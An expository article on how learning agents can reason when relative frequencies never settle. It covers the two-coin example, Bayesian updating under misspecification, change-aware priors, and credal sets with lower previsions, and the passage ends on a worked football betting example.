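# How AI agents can reason when frequencies do not settle: imprecise and game-theoretic probability

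## What does it mean for frequencies not to settle?

Imprecise probability is a group of theories that describe uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, or with lower and upper bounds, where ordinary probability theory uses one distribution. Game-theoretic probability is a separate approach that derives results about chance from a betting game and can do so without any distribution. A learning agent is a person or program that observes outcomes, forms expectations from them and acts. It usually treats the past as a fair sample of the future, and both approaches address cases where it isn't.

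The *relative frequency* of an event is the share of trials so far in which it occurred, such as 0.47 for 47 heads in 100 flips. Relative frequencies *converge* if they eventually stay within any chosen distance, however small, of a single number. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually derive convergence from the assumption that outcomes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every outcome comes from the same distribution and no outcome carries information about another, as with repeated flips of one coin. *Stationarity* is a weaker assumption that allows outcomes to depend on one another but requires the probabilities for a stretch of outcomes to be the same whenever the stretch begins.

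In a *non-stationary* environment, the probabilities that govern outcomes change over time. In the related case of *distribution shift*, the data a model later encounters has a different distribution from the data it learned from. Frequencies can still converge in both cases. Suppose a coin with a 1/3 chance of heads is replaced once by a coin with a 2/3 chance. An agent that learned from the first coin faces a distribution shift, but the overall frequency of heads converges to 2/3 because the early flips become a vanishing share of the total.

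An environment is *non-convergent* if the relative frequency of some event never approaches a single limit. *Stationary Lower Probabilities and Unstable Averages* (Kumar and Fine, 1985) states that if a stationary probability measure has bounded time averages, those averages converge with probability one. Relative frequencies are time averages that always lie between 0 and 1, so if a single probability measure describes a process and its frequencies do not converge, the process must be non-stationary. But a non-stationary process can still have frequencies that converge, as an example with two coins shows.

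### Two coins, two schedules

Cozman and Chrisman (1997), in *Learning Convex Sets of Probability from Data*, describe two sequences of flips that use the same two coins, one with probability 1/3 of heads and the other with probability 2/3. In the first sequence, the coins alternate, starting with the 1/3 coin. The chance of heads changes at every flip, but the average chance over the first n flips is 1/2 when n is even and 1/2 − 1/(6n) when n is odd, so the frequency of heads converges to 1/2. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, point out that the frequency among the odd-numbered flips alone converges to 1/3.

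In the second sequence, the *two-coin sequence*, the coin depends on the number of the flip written in binary. The flip uses the 1/3 coin if the second digit from the left is 0 and the 2/3 coin if it is 1. Flips 4 and 5 (100 and 101) use the 1/3 coin, flips 6 and 7 (110 and 111) the 2/3 coin, flips 8 to 11 the 1/3 coin, and flips 12 to 15 the 2/3 coin. Each coin's run is twice as long as its previous one.

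The arithmetic takes three steps:

1. By flip 2^k the two coins have had about equal use, so about half of the 2^k flips are heads.
2. The next 2^k/2 flips use the 1/3 coin and add 2^k/6 heads. The total is now 2/3 of 2^k, out of 1.5 × 2^k flips, and the frequency is 4/9.
3. The following 2^k/2 flips use the 2/3 coin and add 2^k/3 heads. That makes 2^k heads in 2 × 2^k flips, and the frequency is back at 1/2.

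These are the expected figures for k = 10 and k = 11 (flip 1, whose number has only one digit, uses the 1/3 coin here).

| Flips | Coin | Expected heads so far | Frequency at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,023 | both | 511 | 0.500 |
| 1,024 to 1,535 | 1/3 | 682 | 0.444 |
| 1,536 to 2,047 | 2/3 | 1,023 | 0.500 |
| 2,048 to 3,071 | 1/3 | 1,365 | 0.444 |
| 3,072 to 4,095 | 2/3 | 2,047 | 0.500 |

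Luck does not wash this out. The standard deviation of the frequency after n flips is about 0.47/√n, which is 0.012 at flip 1,535 and less than 0.0005 at flip 1,000,000, while the swing stays at 0.056. What keeps the swing alive is the doubling. When a run ends, it makes up between a quarter and a third of all flips so far, so it can always drag the average with it. Runs of fixed length would lose that power as the record grew, and the frequency would converge to 1/2. (The range lies below 1/2 only because each cycle begins with the 1/3 coin. Swap the coins and the frequency swings between 1/2 and 5/9.)

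A sequence like this has no limit, but it does have *cluster points*, values it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. Formally, c is a cluster point of a₁, a₂, … if for every ε > 0 and every N there is some n ≥ N with |aₙ − c| < ε. For example, 0.47 is a cluster point because the expected frequency passes it near flip 1,249 on the way down and near flip 1,736 on the way up, then again at about twice those numbers, and so on. The value 0.52 is not a cluster point, because chance can push the frequency that high early in the sequence but not infinitely often. The cluster points of the two-coin sequence are exactly the interval from 4/9 to 1/2. The interval has no gaps because flip n moves the frequency by at most 1/n, which eventually becomes too small to cross one.

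Other schedules for the same coins give other intervals. A general theorem by Fröhlich and Williamson implies that, for two coins and independent flips, the set of cluster points is always a closed interval within [1/3, 2/3], possibly a single point, and that every such interval results from some schedule. An agent could record such an interval as a set of probabilities, called a credal set.

### What the law of large numbers leaves open

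An agent cannot tell from a million recorded outcomes whether the frequency converges, because no finite number of outcomes affects a limit. The same million outcomes could be followed by endless fair-coin flips, in which case the frequency converges to 1/2, or by ever longer alternating runs of the two coins, in which case it never converges. A practical difficulty is nearly as serious, since each swing takes longer to observe than the last. The first million flips of the two-coin sequence contain about 20 full swings, and observing 20 more would take about a trillion flips in total.

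Under the strong law of large numbers, the running average of i.i.d. random variables with a finite expectation converges to that expectation with probability one. *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) distinguishes this theorem from an empirical "law" of the same name, the hypothesis that averages in the world will stabilise, and argues that the theorem cannot justify the hypothesis. One reason is that the theorem assumes the i.i.d. model, which is what the agent wanted to establish. The other is that the theorem allows exceptions with total probability zero, and that probability is calculated from the model itself. The set of sequences with convergent frequencies has probability 1 under the i.i.d. model of a fair coin, but probability 0 under the model that generates the two-coin sequence.

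Even someone who accepts the i.i.d. model needs a further assumption to conclude that the frequency in an actual series will be close to the probability. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace this assumption to Jacob Bernoulli, who proved in 1713 that the frequency in a long enough series of independent trials is very probably close to the probability. To apply this result to one actual series, Bernoulli treated very high probability as certainty. Later writers called this step Cournot's principle, which says that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are the foundation of modern probability, accepted the principle but thought the step reasonable only where there is some reason to regard the case at hand as regular, with no special features. He also wrote, in a line that Fröhlich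 and colleagues quote, that in general we have no reason to expect a random phenomenon to have a "definite probability" at all. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a limiting frequency, made convergence an axiom.

Chebyshev's theorem is a version of the law of large numbers that still holds in the two-coin case. It covers independent trials with different distributions, provided their variances stay bounded, and implies that the gap between the running average of the outcomes and the running average of their expected values goes to zero. Gorban (2014), in *Phenomenon of Statistical Stability*, stresses that this does not guarantee that either average has a limit. In the two-coin sequence, both swing together between 4/9 and 1/2.

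### Measured series

Igor Gorban, of the Institute of Mathematical Machines and Systems in Kyiv, tried to find out whether anything in nature behaves this way by studying long physical records. Most of them are measurements rather than counts of events, but a relative frequency is an average of ones and zeros, so the question is still whether an average settles. To measure instability, Gorban computes how much the running average of a series varies over the record and divides that by the average variance of the individual observations. The series is stable if this ratio goes to zero as the record grows. For the two-coin sequence, the ratio would stay around 0.001 however long the record grew.

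Gorban reports these results, among others:

| Series | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mains voltage in a city grid | 60 hours | Running average does not steady |
| Black Sea wave height and period | September 2001 to December 2003 | Statistical forecasts practically impossible beyond 10–12 hours |
| Pacific water temperature, Posyet Bay | October 2010 to May 2011 | Stability vanishes very quickly, even after seasonal filtering |
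| Earth's magnetic field near Moscow | 13 years | Forecasts doubtful beyond several months, practically impossible over several years |
| Daily highest and lowest air temperature | Moscow 1949–1992, Kyiv 1881–1992 | Marked instability after a few weeks |
| Rainfall in the same cities | Same years | Practically stable for decades |
| X-ray source PSR J1012+5307 | 13 years | Average stable throughout, standard deviation unstable after some weeks |

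Gorban concludes from such cases that real processes are in general statistically unstable, though the instability usually matters only over long observation intervals. Gorban's stronger hypothesis is that every physical quantity is unstable, except possibly constants such as the speed of light. That goes too far, because samples are finite and so no experiment can prove the absence of convergence. Gorban concedes that no experiment can prove convergence either, for the same reason.

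Climate records show another way an average can be unsteady. Lovejoy (2017), in *How scaling fluctuation analysis transforms our view of the climate*, splits a stretch of temperature data in half, takes the difference between the averages of the two halves, and measures how that difference changes with the length of the stretch. It typically grows or shrinks as a power H of the length. Averages settle when H is negative and wander when it is positive. Temperature averages settle over stretches longer than the five to ten days that weather systems last, but they start to wander again at about 20 years in the industrial era and at centuries to millennia before it. *Quantification and interpretation of the climate variability record* (2021) estimates H in the settling range at about −0.4. At that value, doubling the stretch cuts the typical difference by 24%, compared with 29% for independent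 data.

This is hard to reconcile with Gorban's finding that air temperature becomes unstable within weeks. The way Gorban measures instability may partly explain the discrepancy. For air temperature, Gorban plots the instability measure as a multiple of its value for uncorrelated noise. A high multiple shows only that averages settle more slowly than averages of independent data would. Long memory has that effect even when the averages do converge. The yearly cycle could add to the effect, since Gorban describes seasonal filtering only for the ocean series.

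The Central England Temperature record is a good example of long memory. *The Structure of Climate Variability Across Scales* (Franzke, Barbosa and colleagues, 2020) examines the record for 1772–2017 and finds warm and cool spells that persist for decades, with correlations that fade as a power of the time lag. The paper's fit implies a spectrum of the form 1/f^β with β = 0.5, where f is the number of cycles per year. By Gorban's own criterion, such a process is stable whenever β is below 1. But its average settles slowly. Halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for independent observations.

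At longer scales the wandering is real, but its cause is in dispute. Franzke and colleagues cite work by Nilsen and others that attributes it to outside forces that change with time, such as the slow cycles in the Earth's orbit. That would make the process non-stationary, but a cyclical force still has a long-run average. The measurements are therefore good evidence for drift and slow settling, but weak evidence for non-convergence in the strict sense. Non-convergence can still be the better model for an agent that will operate for ten years, because a limit that takes ten thousand years to become apparent is of little use to it. Fröhlich and colleagues treat both convergence and divergence as idealisations, and which one fits depends on whether the record looks roughly stable.

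### Beliefs, forecasts and rewards

The standard method for learning from evidence is Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a *hypothesis class*, the list of possible laws it is prepared to consider, and gives each hypothesis H a prior probability P(H). After data D it moves to

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

An agent might start with a class of two hypotheses, "always the 1/3 coin" and "always the 2/3 coin", and give each probability 1/2. One head raises the probability of the second hypothesis to 2/3, and another head raises it to 4/5. A hypothesis with prior probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. The learning problem is *realizable* if the true environment is in the class; otherwise the agent's model is *misspecified*. The two-coin sequence is not in this class, though an agent that thought of it could add it.

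Suppose the chance of heads is always either 1/3 or 2/3, and an agent has not worked out which applies to each flip. The agent may still want beliefs it can defend. If it believes the chance is 0.47, it is wrong at every flip. Believing that the chance lies between 1/3 and 2/3 is less precise but always correct.

A different test of forecasts considers only how well they match the outcomes. It usually takes the form of *calibration*, which means that events given probability 0.7 should happen about 70% of the time. An agent that always announces the running frequency is badly calibrated, because throughout each long run of the 1/3 coin it announces probabilities between 0.44 and 0.50, while heads come up a third of the time.

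Rewards are a third matter, because an agent can earn well with poor beliefs or badly with good ones. Suppose a ticket costs 0.47 and pays 1 if the next flip is heads, and the agent buys one every time. On average it is about 30 ahead at flip 1,023, 39 behind at flip 1,535 and 61 ahead at flip 2,047. These swings double with every cycle, so the average profit per ticket never settles on a value the agent could estimate. A guarantee about its earnings has to take another form, such as a minimum it will earn even in the worst case or a comparison with what another strategy would have earned on the same flips.

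## What does standard Bayesian updating do in such an environment?

The result of standard Bayesian updating depends on which hypotheses the agent starts with. Many Bayesian models treat the order of outcomes as irrelevant. An agent with such a model does badly on the two-coin sequence because it grows more confident with every flip and never notices that the coins change. An agent that expects change can reduce the loss from its errors by a factor of more than a hundred, but it has to decide in advance what kinds of change to expect.

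### Agents that ignore order

A sequence of outcomes is *exchangeable* for an agent if the agent gives every reordering of a finite stretch the same probability. For example, the agent considers HHT, HTH and THH equally likely. Coin flips are exchangeable whether or not the agent knows the coin's bias. If it doesn't know the bias, the flips are not independent for the agent, because each head makes it expect more heads. Every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones is a mixture of independent sequences, a result known as de Finetti's theorem (*An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, 2018).

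The theorem has two parts, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, set out. The first is that the relative frequency of heads converges, with probability one, to some random value Z. The second is that if μ is the distribution of Z, the probability of k heads in n flips is

P(Sₙ = k) = ∫₀¹ C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k heads among n flips. In other words, the agent reasons as if someone had drawn a bias θ from μ once and then flipped that one coin for ever.

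The first part matters here because an agent that judges order irrelevant thereby assigns probability 1 to frequencies settling, even if it has never considered whether they do. No evidence can lower a probability of 1.

The problem remains even though real sequences are finite. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that if an agent considers n flips exchangeable, its probabilities for the first k of them differ by at most 4k/n from those of some mixture of coins. If the agent considers a million flips exchangeable, the difference over the first thousand is at most 0.004.

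Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), over the bias. After h heads in n flips, its probability for heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. On the two-coin sequence, after 2²⁰ flips (about a million), its posterior for the bias has a mean of about 0.500 and a standard deviation of 0.0005. The next half a million flips use the 1/3 coin, and the running frequency falls to 0.444, a drop of 0.056 or about 114 standard deviations. By flip 2²² the standard deviation has halved, so the same swing is about 228 standard deviations. The agent cannot learn from these swings, because its forecasts depend only on the numbers of heads and tails, and the evidence of change is all in their order.

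### What a wrong model converges to

No constant bias generates the two-coin sequence, so this agent's model is misspecified. A misspecified posterior can still converge. The usual measure of how far a hypothesis Q is from the true distribution P is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average amount of log probability that the agent loses per observation by using Q in place of P. Berk showed in 1966, for i.i.d. data and under some restrictions, that the posterior concentrates on the available hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If a coin has bias 0.45 and the agent considers only 1/3 and 2/3, the odds in favour of 1/3 double about every ten flips. After a thousand flips they are around 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, for a hypothesis that is false.

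On the two-coin sequence, there may be no single closest hypothesis. Suppose an agent gives equal prior probability to the biases 0.45 and 0.49. The data favour 0.49 whenever the running frequency is above about 0.47, and 0.45 whenever it is below. At flip 2²⁰ the odds are more than e⁵⁰⁰⁰ to 1 for 0.49. Half a million flips later they are more than e⁶⁰⁰⁰ to 1 for 0.45. The odds reverse again in every cycle, so the agent keeps switching between the two biases for ever, even though it is almost always nearly certain of one of them.

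*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions that rule this out. Let Rₙ(θ) be the probability of the first n outcomes under hypothesis θ, divided by their true probability. The main condition is that for each θ the average (1/n) ln Rₙ(θ) converges to a constant, −h(θ), where h(θ) is the long-run divergence per observation. Other conditions limit the prior weight on hypotheses for which this average settles slowly. The posterior probability of any set of hypotheses then goes to zero if the set's lowest divergence rate is higher than the lowest in the whole class. The lowest rate in the class also limits how far the agent's forecasts can stay from the true probabilities.

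Shalizi's own example meets these conditions. The data come from a binary process in which 1s appear only in blocks of even length, and the agent's hypotheses are Markov chains, in which the next outcome depends on a fixed number of earlier outcomes. Every hypothesis is false, but chains with long enough memories come arbitrarily close to the truth. The agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, yet it always believes that the string 010, which the process never produces, is possible.

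For a constant bias θ, the average log probability of n flips with running frequency f is f ln θ + (1 − f) ln(1 − θ). On the two-coin sequence f never settles, so this average settles only for θ = 1/2, where the two logarithms are equal, and the main condition fails for every other bias. Shalizi grants that a weaker condition might be enough, but doubts that Bayesian updating can work when a hypothesis's fit to past data does not indicate its fit to later data.

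### When opinions merge

A common defence of Bayesian learning is that the choice of prior matters less and less as evidence comes in. The classic result is a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from 1962. Let P and Q be two probability distributions over infinite sequences. P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. If so, then with P-probability one,

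sup |P(D | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(D | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0,

where the supremum is over all events D, including events about the infinite future. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents this as a result about players whose different priors lead to the same beliefs. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) adds a second reading. If P is the truth and Q the agent's prior, a Bayesian learner's predictions eventually become accurate. The same paper calls absolute continuity essentially necessary for merging.

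The easiest way to satisfy the condition is to give the true distribution any positive prior weight. The exchangeable agent violates it as badly as possible, because the event "the frequency of heads has no limit" has probability 0 under its prior and probability 1 under the process that generates the two-coin sequence.

Agreement between agents is also a poor sign of accuracy here. Two agents with different Beta priors soon make almost identical forecasts on the two-coin sequence because both follow the running frequency, yet both are wrong by at least 0.1 on nearly every flip. This is a reason for caution about the claim in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) that agreement between subjects is arguably the best available proxy for objectivity.

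The 2025 paper studies *weak merging*, which requires agreement only about events within a finite horizon, such as the next flip. It shows that data satisfy every algorithmically checkable statistical law of a distribution ν exactly when every computable prior that starts sufficiently close to ν weakly merges with ν on those data. So the agent's prior can differ from the true distribution but must start close to it. A constant-bias prior does not start close to the two-coin process in this sense, because its forecasts never approach 1/3 or 2/3.

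### Are Bayesians too sure of themselves?

A Bayesian agent is certain that its beliefs will converge to the truth. For any hypothesis H about the whole infinite sequence, Lévy's upward theorem (1937) implies that, with probability one under the agent's prior, its probability for H tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false. Belot argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that this requires a kind of arrogance, since the agent must be certain of success even at tasks where failure is typical.

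Belot's main example is an agent that sees a binary sequence one digit at a time and must judge whether the sequence is periodic. Any finite string is compatible with either answer. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* on this question if, whatever the agent has seen, some further data would raise its probability for "periodic" to at least 1/2 and other data would lower it below 1/2. Someone who knows the prior can exploit this:

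1. Show digits from a periodic sequence until the agent's probability reaches 1/2.
2. Continue with digits from a non-periodic sequence until it falls below 1/2.
3. Repeat for ever.

The sequences on which an open-minded Bayesian agent never settles on an answer are typical in a topological sense. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite string can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with, and *meagre* if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Belot proves that the sequences on which the agent eventually settles form a meagre set, even though the agent gives that set probability 1.

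The sharpest criticism has been of the choice of topology as the standard. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that the sequences in which the frequency of heads converges to 1/2 form a meagre set too, although a fair coin produces one with probability 1. An agent whose expectations followed topological size would therefore expect the frequency not to converge to 1/2, even for a fair coin. Cisewski and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022), call Belot's conditions self-defeating for a similar reason, since they require extreme prior beliefs about limiting frequencies. This criticism seems right, because the topology does not depend on anything the agent knows about coins and so is a poor basis for predicting what a coin will do.

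The convergence theorem relies on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Adam Elga, and Nielsen and Stewart in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply by proposing to require only finite additivity, which lets an agent doubt its own convergence. But *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) shows that the resulting beliefs can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. The axiom's exact role is still unsettled, and *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) rejects one proposed account of it. Brian Weatherson instead proposes replacing single priors with imprecise ones.

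In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger argues that most of the worry disappears if one reads the theorems as claims about large but finite numbers of observations. This reading works for questions such as periodicity, which no finite record can answer. It works less well for the two-coin sequence, where the exchangeable agent's error is already clear after a million and a half flips. This case also supports a more modest version of Belot's charge that needs no topology. The agent is certain that the frequency converges and that it will learn whether it does. The frequency does not converge, so both beliefs are false.

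### Priors that expect change

An agent can avoid a prior probability of zero by choosing a different prior. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a precedent involving coin flips. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, an agent that has seen 10 heads in 10 flips gives probability 1/2 to heads on all of the next 11, but probability zero to heads forever. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed putting half the prior on "always heads" and spreading the other half evenly over all possible biases. With this prior, the same 10 heads raise the probability of 11 more to 23/24. An agent can give prior weight to hypotheses about change in the same way.

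A *change-point model* assumes that the bias stays constant for a while, then jumps to a new value at a time the agent does not know. A *drifting-state model* assumes that the bias moves slightly at every step. In a *switching mixture*, a few fixed sources take turns. For the two-coin sequence, a switching agent could know the two coins and assume that they swap with some small probability α before each flip. If q is its probability that the 2/3 coin is in use, each flip involves three steps:

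1. Allow for a swap, by replacing q with q(1 − α) + (1 − q)α.
2. Forecast heads with probability (1 + q)/3.
3. Update on the outcome. Heads double the odds q/(1 − q), and tails halve them.

The first step keeps q from falling below α, however long the 1/3 coin has been in use. If α is one in a million, about 20 more heads than tails bring the odds back to even. The 2/3 coin produces a surplus of one head every three flips on average, so the agent detects a swap after about 60 flips. With 37 swaps in the first 2²⁰ − 1 flips, the agent is badly wrong for only around 2,000 flips in a million.

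A drifting-state agent has a similar safeguard. In the simplest version, the Kalman filter, each outcome x moves the forecast from p to p + K(x − p), where K is a fixed fraction. An agent that believed the coin's bias was constant would shrink K towards zero as data accumulated. With K = 0.01, when the coin is replaced, the forecast takes about 100 flips to cover most of the distance to the new bias, and then fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

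*Generalised Bayesian* methods change the updating rule. One common version raises the old posterior to a power slightly below 1 before each update, so older evidence counts for less. For a coin with a uniform prior, a power of 0.99 multiplies the weight of every earlier flip by 0.99 at each new flip, which gives a memory of about 100 flips. Another version replaces the log-likelihood with a different measure of loss. Shalizi observes that all but one of the paper's main results would also hold for such rules if the average loss still converged. On the two-coin sequence it generally would not, so these methods need a guarantee that does not depend on convergence.

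### A guarantee for every sequence

Mixtures have such a guarantee. Measure a forecaster by its *log loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a forecast of 1/2 always costs 0.693 nats. Suppose the agent mixes hypotheses Q₁, Q₂, … with prior weights w₁, w₂, …, so that its probability for a whole record x of n outcomes is

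M(x) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(x).

When the agent forecasts by Bayes' rule, its successive forecasts multiply to M(x), so its total log loss is −ln M(x). Every term in the sum is non-negative, so M(x) is at least wⱼQⱼ(x) for any single hypothesis j. Taking logarithms gives

loss of the agent ≤ loss of Qⱼ + ln(1/wⱼ).

The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes are generated, so it holds for every sequence, whether or not its frequencies converge and whether or not any hypothesis is true.

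For the two-coin sequence, the natural benchmark is a forecaster that knows which coin is in use, and it loses 0.637 nats per flip on average. Over 2²⁰ flips, the exchangeable agent loses about as much as one that always predicts 1/2, or 0.693 nats per flip, plus about 7 nats in total for learning the bias. It therefore loses 0.0566 × 2²⁰ + 7, or about 59,400, nats more than the benchmark.

For a switching agent, the relevant hypothesis is the actual schedule of coins. Its prior weight is 1/2 for the first coin, times α for each of the 37 swaps, times 1 − α for each of the other million or so flips. With α at one in a million, the negative logarithm of this weight is 0.7 + 511 + 1, or about 513 nats. The other priors in the table differ only in how they treat the swap rate, except the last, which puts weight directly on the binary-digit rule.

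| Agent's prior | Excess log loss over the first 2²⁰ flips (nats) |
|---|---|
| Constant unknown bias, uniform prior | about 59,400 |
| Swap probability 1/1,000 | at most 1,305 |
| Swap probability 1/1,000,000 | at most 513 |
| Unknown constant swap probability, uniform prior | at most 428 |
| Swap probability 1/t before flip t | at most 284 |
| Weight 1/1,000 on the exact schedule | at most 7 |

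The drifting-state agent with K = 0.01 would lose roughly 3,000 nats more than the informed forecaster, because its forecasts never stop fluctuating. Not knowing the coins' biases matters much less. If the switching agent has to learn both biases from uniform priors, the bound rises by about 13 nats. If it assumes a new bias after every swap, the increase is around 100 nats.

The gap also widens with time, because the exchangeable agent's excess grows in proportion to the number of flips, n. With an unknown swap rate, the bound on the excess grows only like (log n)², since there are about 2 log₂ n swaps and each adds at most about ln n. In this second case the excess per flip therefore goes to zero, even though the frequencies never settle.

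This success does not require correct beliefs about the long run. A model with a constant swap probability is stationary and gives each coin half the flips in the long run. An agent that uses it is therefore certain that the frequency of heads converges to 1/2, and is as wrong about convergence as the exchangeable agent. It still forecasts well because it allows for a change of coin. Only the last two priors in the table assign any probability to frequencies that never settle.

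### What no prior can cover

The differences in the table show that the agent still needs a prior over kinds of change. Its guarantee weakens as change becomes frequent and irregular. If swaps happen at random about once every ten flips, specifying the schedule takes about 0.33 nats per flip, even for an agent that knows the swap rate. An agent that always says 1/2 falls 0.057 nats per flip behind the informed forecaster. Above about one swap per hundred flips, the ln(1/w) bound against the true schedule guarantees less than an agent could get by ignoring the data.

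A more basic limit is that some environments cannot be in the agent's mixture at all. Imagine an environment that computes the agent's forecast before each flip and then produces whichever outcome the agent considers less likely. The agent gives each outcome a probability of at most 1/2, so after n flips its probability for the whole record is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Now suppose that the agent's prior had included this exact sequence with some positive weight w. Its probability for the record would then be at least w for every n, which is impossible once 2⁻ⁿ is smaller than w. Every Bayesian forecaster of binary outcomes therefore gives prior probability zero to at least one sequence, and if the forecaster is a program, another program can generate that sequence. (A similar environment defeats any deterministic forecaster that aims to be calibrated.)

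Even an environment that is not hostile can be too complex for an agent to model exactly. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa point out that no easily computed hypothesis can perfectly describe an environment that is harder to compute than the agent's own learning algorithm. They consider this unavoidable for an agent that acts in the physical world, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain other, more complex agents. Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that considers all computable hypotheses, has the same problem. Running it would require a device that can solve the halting problem, and none of its hypotheses describes a world containing such a device. Diffractor and Vanessa propose that the agent try instead to learn properties of its environment that are easy to compute, such as "every other bit is a 0". This hypothesis does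 not specify the remaining bits, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions.

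## What are credal sets and lower previsions?

Imprecise probability represents partial knowledge with a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and closed if it includes its boundary. For a flip that may use either the 1/3 coin or the 2/3 coin, the natural credal set contains every distribution with a probability of heads from 1/3 to 2/3.

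A *gamble* is a bounded payoff that depends on an uncertain outcome. If f(x) is the payoff for outcome x, a distribution p gives the gamble the expected value E_p(f) = Σ p(x) f(x). Over a credal set M this value has a range, and the ends of the range are the *lower prevision* L(f) and the *upper prevision* U(f):

L(f) = min E_p(f) and U(f) = max E_p(f), over all p in M.

A gamble that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected value of 4p − 1, where p is the probability of heads. If p can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, the gamble's lower prevision is 1/3 and its upper prevision is 5/3.

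The *lower probability* and *upper probability* of an event are the lower and upper previsions of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For heads, they are 1/3 and 2/3. Upper previsions can be calculated from lower ones, because U(f) = −L(−f). For an event A, this gives U(A) = 1 − L(not A).

A credal set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution. The *vacuous* set, at the other extreme, contains every distribution, so L(f) is the worst payoff. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) describes a family in between, the *linear-vacuous* sets. Each consists of all mixtures (1 − ε)p + εq, where p and ε are fixed and q can be any distribution. The lower prevision is (1 − ε)E_p(f) + ε min f. If p is a fair coin and ε = 1/3, the set contains every distribution that gives heads a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

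### Buying and selling prices

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* interprets previsions as prices. The agent will buy f at any price below L(f) and sell it at any price above U(f). Between those prices, it is not committed to either. With the credal set for the two coins, the agent buys a heads ticket for less than 1/3, sells one for more than 2/3, and does nothing at 0.47.

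Walley extended the work of Bruno de Finetti, who required a single fair price at which the agent would both buy and sell. De Cooman and Zaffalon explain the objection to this requirement in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*. An agent with little information may have no real preference between buying and selling at some prices, so if it has to choose, its choice is arbitrary and reveals nothing about its beliefs.

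Not every set of prices makes sense. Walley's main requirement is *coherence*. If L gives a price to every gamble on a finite set of outcomes, it is coherent if it meets three conditions for all gambles f and g and every number λ ≥ 0:

1. Bounds: L(f) ≥ min f. The agent will pay at least the smallest amount that f can return.
2. Positive homogeneity: L(λf) = λL(f). Doubling the stakes doubles the price.
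3. Superadditivity: L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g). The agent will pay at least as much for a bundle as for its parts.

For an ordinary expected value, the third condition holds with equality. With a credal set, the lower prevision of a bundle can be greater than the sum of the lower previsions of its parts. In the coin example, a heads ticket and a tails ticket each have a lower prevision of 1/3, but together they are worth exactly 1 because one of them always pays.

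An agent that violates superadditivity can lose money for certain. Suppose its buying prices are 0.60 for the heads ticket, 0.50 for the tails ticket and 1 for the pair. An opponent can then do the following:

1. Sell the agent a heads ticket for 0.59.
2. Sell it a tails ticket for 0.49.
3. Flip the coin and pay 1 on the winning ticket.

The agent pays 1.08, receives 1 and is 0.08 worse off whatever the coin does. This is a *sure loss*.

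*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) distinguishes sure loss from a milder incoherence, in which the agent overlooks what its own prices imply. Quaeghebeur gives an example with three blood groups. The agent gives groups A and B probabilities between 1/8 and 3/8 each, and O a probability between 1/8 and 7/8. No opponent can guarantee a profit from these numbers. But A and B together have a probability between 2/8 and 6/8, so the probability of O must lie in the same range, and the agent's range for it is too wide.

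### From a few prices to all of them

An agent will usually have prices for only a few gambles. *Natural extension* finds the prices for all other gambles that follow from these and assumes nothing more. Suppose a football team wins, draws or loses with probabilities w, d and l, and the agent has made three judgements:

- Its buying price for a ticket on a win is 0.2, so w ≥ 0.2.
- Its buying price for a ticket on a draw is 0.3, so d ≥ 0.3.
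- Its buying price for a bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a defeat is 0, so w ≥ l.

Now someone offers the agent a gamble that pays 10 for a win, 4 for a draw and nothing for a defeat. Its lower prevision is the solution of a linear programme:

minimise 10w + 4d
subject to w ≥ 0.2, d ≥ 0.3, w ≥ l, l ≥ 0 and w + d + l = 1.

The distributions that satisfy the constraints form a credal set, in this case a quadrilateral. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum and maximum occur at corners.

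| Corner (w, d, l) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 4.4 |
| (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | 4.7 |
| (0.20, 0.80, 0) | 5.2 |
| (0.70, 0.30, 0) | 8.2 |

The agent should therefore buy the gamble for anything below 4.4 and sell it for anything above 8.2.

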